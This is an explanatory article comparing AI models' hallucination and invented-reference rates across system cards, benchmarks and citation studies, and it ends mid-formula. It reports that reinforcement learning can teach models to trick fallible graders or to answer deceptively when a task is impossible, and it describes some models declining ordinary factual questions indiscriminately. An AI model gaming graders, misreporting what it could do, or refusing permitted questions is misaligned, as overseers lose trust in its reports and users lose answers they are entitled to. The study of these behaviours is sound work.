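OpenAI calls the change from o3 to gpt-5-thinking a "slight improvement", which is fair. Out of every hundred questions, the new model got one more right and six fewer wrong, and declined to answer five more. Most of the drop in wrong answers therefore came from abstaining. The drop is also about as large as the difference between o3's rate of wrong answers in the April card (0.51) and in the GPT-5 card (0.46). The rate fell much further from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini, nearly all because the newer model abstained more often.

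Both reasoning models beat both non-reasoning models on this test, so in the same card o3 does better than GPT-4o on one closed-book test and more than four times as badly on another. The card can therefore be cited to argue that reasoning models hallucinate more or that they hallucinate less. The results conflict only if hallucination is a single quantity. A model can be better at retrieving a fact that someone asks for and also more inclined to volunteer facts it doesn't know.

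OpenAI's non-reasoning models made no lasting progress on SimpleQA. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) compares two versions of GPT-5 Instant, the default model in ChatGPT. The August version had an accuracy of 0.46 and a hallucination rate of 0.49. The October version, which OpenAI had updated to respond better to people in distress, had 0.44 and 0.52, the same scores as GPT-4o in the August card. The change is small enough to be noise, but it shows that a model's factual scores can drift while its developer is working on something else.

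### What OpenAI says it changed

OpenAI says it trained the GPT-5 models to browse well and to hallucinate less when they rely on their own knowledge. It says it focused especially on complex, open-ended questions that ask for facts, so it added LongFact and FActScore to its tests. The largest falls in hallucination without browsing are therefore on the kind of question OpenAI was trying to get the models to answer better. That makes the falls easier to believe, but less informative about kinds of recall that OpenAI didn't target. It does not mention bibliographic references as a target.

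OpenAI describes its training for honesty in more detail. It acknowledges that reinforcement learning can teach models to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward. To counter this, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle nobody could remove. In others, OpenAI had disabled a search tool or removed an image that the question was about.

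On tests that resembled its training, gpt-5-thinking was deceptive much less often than o3. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. With broken browsing tools, the rate fell from 61% to 11%. The gain was smaller on AbstentionBench, an outside test of whether models decline questions that have no good answer, where the share of such questions that the model recognized rose from 0.44 to 0.53. The model seems to have learned mostly to admit the kinds of failure it had practiced on. If so, the training should have only a limited effect on a question like "who wrote this paper?", where nothing in the prompt is visibly missing. The small fall on SimpleQA is consistent with that.

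OpenAI doesn't describe how it rewarded factual answers, or say whether it penalized wrong answers more than abstentions. It also reports no results for a version of GPT-5 trained without the honesty training, so the improvement could come from that training, from some other change in reinforcement learning, or from pretraining.

### Claude and OpenAI models on the same questions

Shortly before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) published its half of the results on August 27. It compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, mostly with reasoning on, to o3, o4-mini and the non-reasoning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The two hallucination tests did not allow browsing.

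The first test covers real people, using facts from Wikidata. A model might have to supply a date for someone's infobox or write a short biography. One wrong detail makes the whole reply count as a hallucination. The Claude models had very low hallucination rates, mainly because they declined so often. Their refusal rates reached 70% across the hallucination tests. (One press account, *OpenAI and Anthropic share models for joint AI safety testing*, describes this as 70% of the questions the models didn't know, but OpenAI reports it only as a refusal rate.) o3 and o4-mini declined almost ten times less often. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct replies as the Claude models, but also more hallucinated ones.

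For example, when asked for a short biography of Sarah Fisher Ames, Opus 4 replied that it had no reliable information about her. o3 wrote several paragraphs about a sculptor who made busts of Abraham Lincoln, including her birth name and exact dates of birth and death, and OpenAI presents this as a correct answer. The same tendency to answer led o3 to make a mistake when a prompt asked how "the allegations" had affected the career of the poet Asa Benveniste. o3 accepted that there were allegations and replied that they had no effect because he died in 1990. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 corrected the premise, and both Claude models declined to answer.

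GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did better than o3 and o4-mini on the person test, and OpenAI ranked GPT-4o best of all six models. This agrees with the FActScore results and is further evidence against OpenAI's reasoning models of that generation. But the most cautious models in the comparison were also reasoning models, so training to reason doesn't make every developer's models as ready to answer as o3.

On the second test, SimpleQA, the OpenAI models nearly always answered, as they had on SimpleQA Verified, while the Claude models often declined. Sonnet 4 declined 81% of the music questions and 33% of the history questions. Declining kept many false statements out of the Claude models' replies, but the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. If the Claude models declined the questions they were most likely to get wrong, the answers they did give should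 have been right more often than o3's, unless they could answer fewer of the questions correctly to begin with.

OpenAI suggested that its models do poorly in such tests because it optimized them on the assumption that they could browse. The LongFact results suggest that this doesn't fully explain the problem. Even with browsing on, o3 made false claims at rates of 4.5% and 5.1% on the two parts of that test, while GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, had rates of about 1% with browsing off.

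Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that OpenAI's models should refuse to answer more often and Anthropic's should answer more.

### A test that penalizes wrong answers

Since November 2025 the main independent record has been *AA-Omniscience*, a closed-book test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, science, software and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The prompt tells models that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The main score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and scales the result to run from -100 to 100. Only three of the 36 models in the original paper scored above zero.

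The test is less relevant to references than its subject matter suggests, because Artificial Analysis removed questions about publishing details or page numbers to measure knowledge of a topic rather than of particular sources. Law is a partial exception. One sample question asks for the 2020 Privy Council case that addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, which is close to what a lawyer might ask a chatbot. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) ranks Claude 4.1 Opus first in law at launch, though it scored only 4.8 overall.

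Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", with an unusual definition: wrong answers divided by all the questions the model didn't get fully right, including those it declined. This measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer. The rate can be very high even for a model that is seldom wrong. The table converts it to the two rates used elsewhere. The calculated columns are approximate, and the last one leaves out partly correct answers. The figures for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis (2026).

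| Model | Right | Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" | Wrong answers ÷ all questions | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 64% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 26% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers were slightly more likely to be wrong than GPT-5's, because Haiku could answer so few questions correctly. Yet by the firm's measure, Haiku looks three times as reliable. About a quarter of Claude Fable 5.1's answers were wrong, compared with more than half of GPT-5's, although the two models have similar "hallucination rates".

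GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about half of all the questions, even when the prompt asked it to abstain if unsure. This result is a useful check on the August system card. OpenAI had made the model's long answers much more accurate, but had not made it reluctant to guess at hard factual questions.

Comparisons of reasoning and non-reasoning models on this test are suggestive at best. Jackson and colleagues list GPT-5 with its thinking set to minimal among the models that know a lot but guess too much, so cutting most of the thinking did not make it cautious. Even at that setting, GPT-5 is a model trained to reason, and OpenAI points out that it differs from ChatGPT's non-reasoning model. Llama 3.1 405B, a non-reasoning model from 2024, did better overall than Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer and generally stronger reasoning model. But by spring 2026, two reasoning versions of Grok 4.20 had the lowest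 rates on Artificial Analysis' list, at 17% and 22%.

### From GPT-5.1 to Gemini 4

OpenAI's models did not improve steadily after GPT-5. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows*, a secondhand account of a later system card, reports that the share of incorrect claims in ChatGPT-like conversations was 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI originally reported 4.5% for GPT-5 Thinking, so the test or the grader must have changed, and the earlier and later figures can't be treated as one series.

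On AA-Omniscience, OpenAI's models first became more likely to guess, then less likely. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, GPT-5 guessed wrongly on 81% and GPT-5.6 Sol on 92%, by Artificial Analysis' measure. This rate then fell to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, according to the firm's *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), while accuracy rose by four points. The earlier increase may not mean more false answers in total. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right, and a model with that accuracy and a 92% rate would be wrong on 40% of all questions, fewer than GPT-5. The fall from Sol to Astra is easier to interpret because Astra also answered more questions correctly, without using search.

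OpenAI's own figures for Astra are harder to use. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement from September 3. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI explained that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and leaves out even the number of questions. Astra's rate is well below Sol's in every version of the figures and in the independent test, but without a description of the task, readers cannot tell how much the improvement depends on memory.

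Anthropic's models, by contrast, began answering more questions. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the AA-Omniscience questions. When it didn't get a question right, it was slightly more likely than Fable 5 to give a wrong answer instead of declining. But it also got more questions right, which almost exactly offset this and left its overall score unchanged. So within about a year both companies had moved in the directions Zaremba suggested, although the Claude models could attempt more questions without scoring lower because they could answer more of them correctly.

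Google's change was the largest. Gemini 3 Pro led the test in November 2025 with an overall score of 13, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* credits mainly to its accuracy, 14 points above Grok 4's. Those figures imply that it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions, or some 85% of those it didn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision, dropped the questions that had become too easy. On this version, two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they didn't answer correctly. The change of questions can hardly explain a gap that wide. A model's usefulness also depends on how many questions it can answer correctly, and the next-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that can't have stored many facts.

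Claude Fable 5.2 leads the revised test overall with a score of 67, getting 79% of the questions right and about 12% wrong. Artificial Analysis also lists its results at lower thinking settings. At least for this model, going from the "high" setting to the maximum raises accuracy from 77% to 79% without increasing the share of wrong answers, which stays at 12% or 13%.

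## How often do models invent references when they cannot search?

PersonQA, SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience test memory for facts, but several groups have also counted invented references directly. In their 2026 results, models invented from about a tenth to nearly all of their references, with reasoning models near both ends of that range. A model's size and release date predict its rate better than whether its developer trained it to reason. Two results, one from Japanese law and one from research mathematics, favor the popular view that reasoning training makes models invent more references. In both, the models that invented more references also gave many more references in total.

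### One missing reference in biomedicine

Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models without web search to supply its title, authors, journal, year and identifier. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that did not appear in any of four indexes. Another 30.9% named a real paper with a working identifier, and 12.0% named a real paper without one. In the remaining 1.7%, the model declined. Only 14.9% of responses were correct in every field.

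The average pools flagships with very small models, so it is a poor guide to any particular model. It may also overstate how often models invent references in ordinary writing, because most of the passages come from places where someone had already failed to cite a real source. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the researchers removed was itself a published fabrication. The models rarely repeated these fabrications and instead made up new ones. The five models released in 2026 had a lower rate, 35.3%, and most of their fabrications came from two of them, Mistral Small and Grok 4.3. Without Mistral Small, the rate would be about 24%.

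OpenAI and DeepSeek supplied the models that come closest to a comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning:

| Model | Reasoning model? | Released | Fabricated | Real, with a working identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | May 2024 | 35.9% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | April 2025 | 38.1% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | December 2025 | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | April 2026 | 14.5% | 75.8% |
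| GPT-4o-mini | No | July 2024 | 83.4% | 8.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | August 2025 | 78.6% | 5.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | August 2025 | 89.2% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | January 2025 | 33.6% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Optional | August 2025 | 43.9% | 45.4% |

Reasoning training did not appear to raise fabrication in these results. The fabrication rates of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 were within three percentage points of one another, and GPT-5.5 fabricated less than half as often as any of them. The rate changed far more between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which are both reasoning models, than between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2. Topaz and colleagues acknowledge that later training data may partly explain GPT-5.5's lower rate.

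GPT-4o-mini, which had no reasoning training, has a rate between those of the gpt-oss models, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download. The gpt-oss models are therefore not good evidence for the popular claim that reasoning training makes models invent more references. Size also made a difference in other model families. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, named a real paper with a working identifier 13.1% of the time, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 34.6% of the time. The gap was wider between Meta's two Llama 4 models, which are not reasoning models, with 2.2% for Scout and 36.5% for the larger Maverick.

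DeepSeek-R1 always thinks before it answers, while V3.1 can run with thinking on or off. R1 fabricated less, and when it named a real paper, it got the author list right 46.0% of the time, compared with 21.6% for V3.1. The difference in fabrication may be partly noise because there were only 69 passages. For example, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's share of fully correct references runs from 41.8% to 66.9%.

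A more serious limitation is that Topaz and colleagues do not say how much thinking each model did. Several of the models let the caller choose, and the choice can matter. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports one such effect. The table therefore compares products at whatever settings the researchers used.

Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half the requests, while the earlier Opus 4.6 almost never declined. Of the references they gave, about 21% of Opus 4.8's and 19% of Opus 4.6's matched no paper. If Opus 4.8 had declined mainly the requests it couldn't answer, its share of unmatched references should have been well below Opus 4.6's. Either it declined somewhat indiscriminately or it could recall fewer papers to begin with. Opus 4.8 gave users fewer false references, but also far fewer real ones. It provided a real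 paper with a working identifier for 34.8% of requests, less than half of Opus 4.6's share.

### Lists of papers on a topic

Other studies ask for several references at once. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, by the engineer M. Z. Naser, covers ten small and mid-sized models. Naser asked every model for at least eight papers on each of 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and told it to cite only papers it was confident existed. Software searched three databases for every reference. It failed to confirm 11.4% of GPT-5-mini's references and 56.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, with the other eight models in between.

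Naser left out o3 and DeepSeek-R1, expecting specialized reasoning models to behave differently, but still included two reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. They invented references at a rate of 23.3%, compared with 45.3% for OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model. These results are among the most favorable to reasoning training in any of the counts, but they are weaker evidence than they appear.

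The failure rates for references produced from memory are probably well above the headline rates, which seem to include references picked from a list. In a separate condition, Naser gave the models a list of candidate papers and asked them to pick five. Across all models, 41.7% of references failed the check, but the rate was 74.1% when the prompt asked for recent papers and 55.0% when it asked for seminal ones. Both rates are above the overall average, so the total must include other references that failed less often, as references copied from a list of real papers would.

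This could matter most for the GPT-5 models, which gave fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini. If they gave short lists from memory but still picked five papers from each supplied list, copied references would make up more of their total and lower their rates of invented references. The two models also named the same papers far more often than most pairs of models did. This may be because many of their references came from the same supplied lists, though shared training could also explain it. Naser doesn't publish each model's rate for each condition, so this is a guess.

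This problem affects the raw number of unconfirmed references less, since copied references should mostly pass the check. For the same prompts, GPT-5-mini gave 406 unconfirmed references and GPT-4o-mini gave 3,542. GPT-5-mini produced far fewer bad references, but perhaps partly because it gave fewer references from memory.

The rates also depend on how strictly references are matched. Naser's software scored each reference out of 100, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for authors and year, and treated anything below 80 as hallucinated. A real title with the wrong authors and the wrong year therefore counts as hallucinated. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces GPT-4o-mini's rate from 45.3% to 16.7% and GPT-5-mini's from 11.4% to 9.3%. GPT-5-nano's rate is then 17.8%, slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini's. The lower threshold probably gives a more accurate count of works that don't exist,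 because an automated web check of 75 references that scored between 65 and 79 found that 71 were real.

Among unconfirmed references, 37% of GPT-5-mini's and 29% of GPT-5-nano's bore only a loose resemblance to any real work, compared with 1% to 3% for nearly every other model. Those models' failures were mostly slightly garbled versions of real papers. GPT-5-mini's errors were therefore more likely than other models' to be new inventions. Naser's data can't show whether reasoning training contributed to this difference.

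The rate rose between Anthropic's small models, whereas it fell between OpenAI's. Claude Haiku 3.5 had a rate of 48.8%, and its successor, Haiku 4.5, had a rate eight points higher. Haiku 4.5 can think before it answers, but Naser doesn't say whether it did so in this test.

Naser also reports that no model gave a reference in 3,030 responses to prompts that told the models not to cite specific papers, and concludes that asking for references causes the fabrication. The result shows that the models can follow that instruction, but not what they would do if a prompt neither requested references nor discouraged them.

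### Exactly thirty references, and no apologies

For *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for exactly 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in 40 areas of computer science. The prompt forbade explanations and apologies, so a model that followed the instructions could not decline or give a shorter list. Of the 331,809 usable references, 50.3% had a title that did not closely match that of any real work. The researchers checked 400 of these by hand and confirmed 392. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest rate, 14.23%, and Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B the highest, 94.93%.

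When Xu and colleagues tested the models offline, GPT-5's rate of invented references was 42.54%, slightly better than the 44.22% of Llama 4 Maverick, which has no reasoning training. GPT-5's rate was 58.97% when they switched on web search and chain-of-thought prompting together. Averaged across both conditions, GPT-5's rate was 50.92%, worse than Maverick's 45.84%.

The experiment can't show that thinking makes GPT-5 invent more references, because the search tool, or the two together, might have caused the change. Oddly, search did little good. For nine of the 13 models, switching settings changed the rate by less than one point in either direction. Xu and colleagues controlled the settings through a third-party service and warn that the results may not reflect each developer's full search or reasoning tools.

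The share of invalid references rose with the publication year a model gave, from 27.61% for 2000 to 98.75% for 2025. Naser also found that every model did worse on recent papers than on seminal ones. Recent papers have had less time to appear in other texts, and a model's training data contains nothing about papers published after its cutoff.

According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*, the paper on OpenScholar, a system that looks up papers before it answers, found that 78% to 98% of the titles other language models gave in their reference lists were fabricated, with the highest rates in biomedicine. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced in February that Nature had accepted the paper.

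### Why the same model gets different rates

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* that studies of invented references are hard to compare because they request references in different ways, check different fields and define hallucination differently. Comparing results for the models that appear in more than one of the three large counts shows how much these differences matter.

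| Model | Topaz and colleagues, biomedicine | Naser, four fields, bar at 80 | Naser, bar at 65 | Xu and colleagues, computer science, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 43.9% | 28.9% | 14.0% | 14.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.1% | 33.5% | 11.8% | 44.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 81.4% | 49.4% | 18.0% | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.4% | 45.3% | 16.7% | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.7% | 56.8% | 22.8% | |
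| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.6% | | | 59.7% |

Of the five models tested by both Topaz and colleagues and Naser, Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest rate of invented references in the first study and the highest in the second. Its refusals explain only part of this difference. Haiku declined 14.9% of the biomedical requests, but even among the references it gave, the share that were fabricated, about 38%, was still the lowest of the five. Perhaps it can name one real paper for a given passage more easily than eight on a topic, but neither study tests that.

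The rate of invented references varies widely by subject. In *GhostCite*, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 2.6% for computer vision and 52.5% for a miscellaneous category. The rate also depends on how freely the model can choose papers. A model that has to list papers in a whole field can fall back on famous ones, and the real papers that came up most often in *GhostCite* included classics such as U-Net, a 2015 method for analyzing medical images. A model filling a gap in a biomedical paragraph, as in the test by Topaz and colleagues, has to supply a source for one claim. They accepted any real paper, relevant or not, but the passage still steers the model toward a narrow topic.

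These rates can be used to compare models within one study, but not across studies. The difference between GPT-5's offline rate in *GhostCite* (42.5%) and GPT-4o's in Topaz and colleagues (35.9%) doesn't show that reasoning training made models invent more references, because the two models answered different requests about different subjects.

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) makes a closer comparison by testing pairs of models of the same size and family. DeepSeek trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to imitate R1's reasoning, and these were worse at recalling references than Alibaba's own chat versions. When asked for 15 references, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek version had a total accuracy of 0.4%. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek version was less accurate than Alibaba's on every bibliographic field, especially identifiers.

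This is evidence that training a model to reason can make it worse at recalling references. But the imitators learned from example answers, with no reinforcement learning of their own, so something else must have caused the decline. The cause might be narrower training, since DeepSeek's examples concentrated on reasoning, whereas Alibaba's chat versions were trained broadly as assistants. R1 itself, which did go through reinforcement learning, was among the better models in the biomedical study.

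### Court cases and statutes

Invented court cases can do more immediate harm than invented papers, because a lawyer who cites one in a filing may face sanctions. *Large Legal Fictions*, a study of legal hallucinations by Matthew Dahl and colleagues, described the problem in January 2024, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Several closed-book tests have since included reasoning models, but none cleanly measures how often models with and without reasoning training invent cases.

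Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) built *LegalCiteBench* from 1,000 recent American court opinions. They described the legal problem in each opinion and asked 21 models which cases the court had cited. A correct answer had to include the volume, the series of law reports and the page, as in "466 U.S. 668". The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. Reasoning training made no consistent difference among OpenAI's small models: o4-mini scored 5.7, GPT-4o-mini 2.4 and GPT-5-mini 1.8.

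A real and relevant case counts as a miss if the court did not cite it, so the low scores don't mean that the models invented more than nine cases in ten. Chen and colleagues also report a "misleading answer rate", which is how often a model named a specific case when it did badly. The rate was 99.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 96.9% for o4-mini and 89.2% for GPT-5-mini, the lowest of the 21 models.

The two reasoning models appeared slightly more willing to hold back. However, the researchers normally limited each answer to 400 tokens, and a reasoning model can use that many on thinking alone. Some of GPT-5-mini's apparent caution and low score could come from answers that were cut off at the limit.

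Statutes are easier to cite correctly from memory than court decisions. A country has far fewer of them, and other texts quote the important sections repeatedly. *NitiBench+* (2026) asked 33 models questions about Thai law and counted citations to laws or sections that do not exist. When working from memory, the 13 proprietary models and two open-weight DeepSeek models invented almost none. Qwen3-8B, a small model, invented 19.2% of the sections it cited. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that reasoning training makes invention unavoidable, because most leading proprietary models were reasoning models by late 2026.

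The best evidence for the popular claim comes from the Japanese bar exam. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, gave 21 essay questions to o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. A law graduate then went through the answers and checked every mention of a law or precedent. These are the results when the models saw only the question:

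| Model | Mentions per answer | False mentions per answer | Share of mentions that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 32.4 | 11.2 | 34.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.9 | 1.0 | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9 | 0.6 | 11.7% |

The first two columns of figures are calculated from the published totals. o3 mentioned legal sources 6.6 times as often as GPT-4o, and its mentions were three times as likely to be false, so it produced about 20 times as many false mentions. The larger number of mentions contributed more to this increase than the higher error rate did. On PersonQA, the extra wrong answers came about equally from answering more questions and from being wrong more often.

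o3's higher rate of false mentions may partly reflect the kinds of sources it cited. Across all three models, 66.9% of the mentions of precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of the mentions of laws. If o3 cited precedents more often than GPT-4o did, its overall rate would be higher even if it were just as accurate on each kind of source. Choi and colleagues don't break down the results by both model and kind of source, so readers can't check this. The false mentions also include real laws that the models misquoted, not just invented sources. Legal experts rated o3's essays higher, giving them an average of 29.8 out of 100, compared with 16.2 for GPT-4o's.

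Adding sample answers and the text of the relevant statutes to the prompt helped, but 22.8% of o3's mentions were still false. Search doesn't solve the problem either. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in longer conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding, and required a citation for each factual claim. Even the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%, in part because the sources it cited did not always support what it had written.

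### When newer models cite more

The bar exam did not require a list of references, so the number of sources mentioned was largely up to o3. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a paper about research-level mathematics, describes a similar pattern in newer models without internet access. DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5, all from 2026, cited far more references than the 2025 models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. The number of invented references per response rose in all four pairs the researchers compared, and rose several-fold in three, but the share of references that were fake did not rise in every pair.

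Readers of the newer models' answers therefore see more invented references, even where each reference is at least as likely to be real as before. Adding reasoning training can't fully explain the increase, because R1 was already a reasoning model.

The paper conjectures that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for supporting their claims with sources. Models would then learn that a good answer contains references, and without a search tool they would keep citing and make up what they would otherwise have looked up. This would also fit o3, which OpenAI trained to use search. The researchers did not test the explanation by training a model with and without search.

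*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows that a reward can change how much a model cites. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model on legal questions, with a reward that favored citations. The number of citations per answer rose about tenfold, from 0.056 to 0.609. On a set of 84 test questions, the trained model produced 12 case names, five of which were *Boxx v. Long*. Another, *Bowers v. Hardy*, resembles *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a real Supreme Court case from 1986. All 12 passed an automatic check that they looked like proper case names, but the researchers did not look them up in a case database, so the experiment does not establish how many of the new citations were invented.

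## Why are the details of a reference so hard to remember?

A reference that a model gives from memory can only be as good as what the model stored in training. References are hard to store because they consist largely of arbitrary facts, which no rule implies. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, contrast such facts with ones a model can derive. A model can work out that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen the comparison, but it has to learn that *The Shining* came out in 1977. Similarly, a paper's subject narrows down the likely journals and perhaps the decade, but a model can't work out the fourth author's name from it.

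### One wrong field is enough

The biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues shows which fields go wrong. Among the 7,581 references that named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right in 97.1%, the year in 95.8% and the author list in 51.7%. If errors in the three fields were independent, the share with everything right would be:

0.971 × 0.958 × 0.517 ≈ 0.48

The observed share was 48.3%. The match is weak evidence that the errors really are independent, because the journal and year were almost always right and the total therefore had to land near the author figure. It does show that author lists are the weak point. Perfect journals and years would have raised the total only to about 51%, while perfect author lists would have raised it to about 93%. (The 51% allows for 103 references without named authors, which Topaz and colleagues left out of the author figure but counted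 as wrong in the total.)

An author list is a series of arbitrary facts. If a model had an independent 92% chance of getting each name right, it would have only a 51% chance of getting a list of eight names right. Real errors were less evenly spread, since models usually got the first author right and invented the others. The scoring also accepted a correct list that ended early with "et al.", so a model could lower its risk of error by naming fewer people.

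These percentages describe metadata errors in references to real papers, but most failures were in the title, because more than half of all responses named no real paper. When the title was real but the identifier failed, the journal was right only 67.7% of the time and the year 65.0%. So errors tend to cluster in the same references, as we would expect if models remember some papers well and others hardly at all.

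### Facts that appear only once

The best-known theory of such errors starts from facts that appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala proved the original result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and Kalai and colleagues extended it in 2025 to cover questions and abstentions.

Suppose the training text states many people's birthdays. Celebrities' birthdays appear many times, while other people's appear only once, in an obituary. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often the next statement will be new from the share of statements that occur only once. If 20% of the statements are about people whose birthdays appear once, then about 20% of further statements would be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The model can only guess these birthdays, and because all 365 dates are equally likely, it would almost always be wrong.

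The model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". But pretraining teaches it to match the training text, and a model that said this for every unfamiliar name would say it more often than people do in that text. It would be miscalibrated, meaning its probabilities would not match how often things occur in the text. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining pushes this miscalibration toward zero, because as long as any remains, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its training score.

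They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate of any model trained on N examples satisfies:

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of all the model's responses that are false. The other terms are below, with values for a hypothetical case of 100 million training examples about birthdays.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| sr | Singleton rate: the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N | 0.200 |
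| 2/E | E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, here 364 | 0.005 |
| (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Allowance for chance in the training sample | 0.015 |
| δ | Miscalibration: the gap between the model and the training text in how often they give answers that the model rates above a probability of 1/E | 0 |
| Minimum err | | 0.180 |

At least 18% of the model's responses would be false. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a perfectly calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20% in this case, so the 18% minimum is close to the lowest rate such a model can achieve. The theorem gives a weaker bound for small training sets. With a million examples, the allowance for chance grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%.

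A model may have memorized every fact it saw only once, and the theorem doesn't imply that it gets those facts wrong. The number of these facts matters because it indicates how many others never appeared in the training data. The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts, so a birthday that appears 1,000 times counts 1,000 times in the total.

The proof makes the simplifying assumptions that the training text contains no false statements and that each question has a single right answer, which is random, unrelated to any other, and can be written in only one way. It also assumes that the questions people ask follow the same distribution as those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where that last assumption fails, and it probably fails for references, since people have more reason to ask a chatbot about an obscure paper than a famous one.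 But real references are not completely random, so a model that has learned which researchers work together can guess a coauthor more accurately than the theorem allows.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on training sets in which they controlled how many facts appeared once. Each fact was structured much like a reference, joining an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 of these statements. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The error rate could stay below the share of once-seen facts because miscalibration rose too. When they fine-tuned language models on short biographies, hallucination also increased with the share of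 once-seen facts.

Miao and Kearns cut hallucination by up to 40% by artificially repeating as few as 5% of the training examples. This is relevant to commercial models because their developers try to remove duplicates from the training text, which may leave some repeated facts appearing only once.

### Why published papers should be easy

By this theory, models should have little trouble with references, because even a paper nobody cites usually appears in several places. Kalai and Vempala make an exception for very recent publications, which fits the higher rates of invented references that *GhostCite* found for later publication years. For older publications, they see no statistical reason why models must hallucinate titles, and suggest limited capacity as a possible cause. Even a model with far more parameters than there are papers has to use them to store many other things.

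*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* offers a similar explanation, that a neural network is simply a poor way to store bibliographies. A database of titles compiled from the same training text would be more reliable. A second inequality covers this case:

err ≥ 2 × opt − V/E − δ

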